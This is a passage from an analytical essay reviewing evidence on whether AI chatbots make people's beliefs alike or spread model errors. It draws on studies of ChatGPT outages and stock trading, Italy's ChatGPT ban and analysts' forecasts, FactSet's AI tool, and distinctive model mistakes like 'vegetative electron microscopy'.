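Sudden losses of access make it much easier to separate models' influence from other causes than gradual trends do. If ChatGPT makes investors share its errors, their trades should become less alike when it stops working, and the drop in similarity should be largest where ChatGPT is wrong. Technical failures are useful for this test because they are mostly unrelated to the stock market.

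People trade less when ChatGPT is down. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) studied its outages in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* Trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange fell by about 6% during eight major outages, according to SMU, the Singapore university where Cheng and Lin work. Xiaoxue He (2026), in *When ChatGPT Stops Talking*, examined whether the remaining trades also became less alike. The study covers 21 outages in 2023 and 2024, lasting between 16 minutes and six and a half hours. It compares trading in 2,340 American stocks during each outage with trading at the same times on the previous five trading days.

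| Measure | ChatGPT available | ChatGPT down |
|---|---|---|
| Share of price movements within an industry that follow one common pattern | 20.8% | 14.1% |
| The same share for the whole market | 17.0% | 11.4% |
| Volume of trading by individual investors | baseline | 5.6% lower |
| Short-term price volatility | baseline | about 9% lower |

Measures of disagreement between investors also rose during outages. Xiaoxue He concludes that ChatGPT is a "belief homogenizer" that makes individual investors overreact together.

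This is the most direct evidence that access to a chatbot makes people act alike, but it is still indirect. The study inferred disagreement from unusual trading volume and did not observe anyone's beliefs. Prices also reflect trades by professionals and computers. Individual investors' orders, which the study measured directly, were not significantly more one-sided with ChatGPT than without it. The data contain about 1.6 million observations but cover only 21 outages, so a few unusual days could have a large effect on the results.

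Investors might also trade alike because ChatGPT helps them understand the same accurate news. To distinguish this from overreaction, Xiaoxue He checked how prices moved afterwards. When ChatGPT was available, prices tended to rise three to five days after heavy selling by individual investors, which suggests that they had overreacted. This pattern weakened during ChatGPT outages.

For buying, the paper reports no significant difference between outages and normal periods, but Xiaoxue He's later conference slides show one after three days (t = −2.79). Heavy buying tended to precede lower returns during outages but not when ChatGPT was working. On those figures, ChatGPT may have made investors worse at choosing when to sell but better at choosing what to buy.

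Cheng and colleagues interpret similar market changes more favourably. In an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Trading with ChatGPT* (2025), they report that during outages individual trades moved prices less and prices were less volatile. They take this as a sign that fewer well-informed people were trading. They also find that trading with AI makes prices more informative in the long run. Xiaoxue He's study found the same two short-term changes but took them as signs of less herding. Short-term price movements alone cannot show which interpretation is right.

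Chatbots may also be mostly repeating what investors already think. A researcher who studied investors' questions to an AI system told CUHK Business School in Hong Kong that generative AI "aggregates and echoes existing market sentiment". AI's effect on markets may depend on where people use it. Lin Peng and co-authors found that AI-written posts on Seeking Alpha, an investment site with editors, helped prices reflect information, while those on the Reddit forum WallStreetBets amplified uninformed trading.

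### Did anyone move towards a known model error?

None of these studies compared investors' trades with what ChatGPT was telling people at the time, but models do have leanings in finance that researchers could look for. ThinkAdvisor's *Chatbots chase headlines when picking stocks, research finds* (2026) reports that a version of ChatGPT managing a portfolio of about 20 assets favoured large technology companies and kept 18% to 20% of the money in the chip maker Nvidia. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast seemed to follow a similar pattern. A study co-written by Jochen Hartmann of the Technical University of Munich examined related risks in models' investment advice, including putting too much money in one region or industry and chasing recent trends.

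Researchers could therefore check whether individual investors buy less Nvidia, relative to similar companies, when ChatGPT is down. A drop would show only that investors follow the models' tendency to favour Nvidia. A large holding in one company is risky, but it reflects a forecasting error only if the models' return forecasts are higher than the evidence supports.

Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, found that Italian financial analysts issued fewer and less accurate forecasts while Italy banned ChatGPT. The analysts also relied more on information about the whole industry. Output fell more among analysts whose earlier reports showed signs of AI use, which strengthens the case that the ban caused the fall.

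These results are evidence against a simple story in which ChatGPT spreads errors. Competing analysts also have industry-wide information in common, so losing ChatGPT may even have made their forecasts more alike, though Bertomeu and colleagues do not report in their summary whether it did. Xiaoxue He notes that another study of the ban, by Even-Tov and others, found that investors' holdings became more correlated and their portfolios more volatile. That probably means that each investor's stocks became more likely to rise and fall together, not that different investors chose the same stocks.

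In December 2023 the financial data company FactSet added a generative AI system to its platform at no extra cost. *Generative AI for Analysts* (Xue, Zhang and Zhu, 2025) compared reports that cited FactSet with reports that used other sources, in a sample of 46,853 company analyses. After the change, FactSet-based reports covered 24% more topics and drew on 26% more sources, but their earnings forecasts became less accurate relative to other analysts'.

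Xue and colleagues found better evidence that accuracy fell because analysts were overloaded than because they copied the AI's mistakes. The decline occurred mainly among analysts who covered complicated sets of companies, worked in small teams or revised several forecasts on the same day. A statistical model given the same information showed no such decline, so the information had probably not become worse. The study shows that people can make more errors after adopting AI without copying the AI's errors, although the researchers could not tell which analysts had used the AI system.

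The increase in topics also doesn't show that the analysts' work as a whole became more varied. Suppose ten analysts each cover five topics that nobody else covers, and an AI system then leads them all to cover the same six. Each report now covers 20% more topics, but the group as a whole covers only six, down from 50.

To run the missing test, researchers would ask the models available before the ban to forecast the same companies' earnings, then check whether Italian analysts' errors became less correlated with the models' errors once the ban began. They would have to prevent the models from using information about later results, and would need the original versions, which developers often withdraw.

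### Errors that identify their source

Some mistakes are so odd that people would hardly ever make them independently. Researchers can use such a mistake to trace the influence of language models on human work. They first confirm that models make the mistake, preferably models from several developers. Then they search for it in human work from before and after those models appeared, and check whether later writers copied it from one another.

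A tracer can be far more informative than an overused word. Suppose the false claim appears in one in 10,000 texts written with a model's help and one in 100 million texts written without it. Finding the claim in a text multiplies the odds that the writer used a model by 10,000. The word "these" in an abstract can multiply those odds by three at most, because a third of abstracts would have contained it without a model's help.

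Invented references are a similar sign, since nobody can have found a non-existent paper in a library. Holzwarth and colleagues cite several studies that found such references becoming more common, and infer that scientists sometimes fail to check what a model writes.

In *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (2025), Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri traced the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", which names a technique that does not exist. It apparently began when software digitising a 1950s biology article joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next. GPT-3 completed passages from the original articles with the false phrase, while the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5, so models from two developers shared it. By early 2025, the phrase had appeared in 22 papers indexed by Google Scholar.

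The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" could also have come from a mistranslation of Persian, in which the words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. Two papers by Iranian scientists used the phrase in 2017 and 2019, before GPT-3 existed. Scanning electron microscopy is a common technique, so a translator could make the same mistake without a model. The phrase's presence in GPT-4o and Claude makes them plausible sources for some of the later papers, but it does not prove that any particular author used one.

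A nonsense phrase in a paper suggests that the authors and reviewers did not read carefully, rather than that they came to believe in the technique it names. Better evidence of propagation would be people repeating a false claim in their own words, defending it or acting on it. The errors most likely to mislead a group are also harder to trace than a nonsense phrase. If several models put the chance of a recession ten points too high, people who adopt that estimate will sound reasonable, and their wording will not show where it came from.

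### The signs and their rival explanations

| Sign | Main rival explanation | Present status |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists study a narrower range of topics | AI methods suit topics with plentiful data | Hao and colleagues found a small narrowing for AI methods in general; the effect of chatbots on research topics is uncertain |
| ChatGPT users' messages become less varied after updates | Different users or tasks | Mixed results from three updates; diversity sometimes rose |
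| Model-favoured words spread in papers | Models insert the words and authors don't absorb them | Strong evidence that scientists use models; no evidence about their beliefs |
| Model-favoured words spread in speech | The words were already becoming popular | Good evidence of influence on vocabulary, later reversed for "delve"; no evidence about beliefs |
| Investors trade more alike when ChatGPT is available | ChatGPT helps them understand the same accurate news | Indirect evidence from 21 outages; mixed evidence of overreaction |
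| Investors copy models' preference for large technology companies | Models and investors follow the same headlines | Models show the preference; none of the outage studies tested copying |
| Analysts' errors move towards models' errors | Overload, or the same misleading news | Not tested; Italian analysts became less accurate without ChatGPT |
| Models' distinctive mistakes appear in human work | People made the same mistake independently | Documented in small numbers; unclear whether anyone believed the claims |
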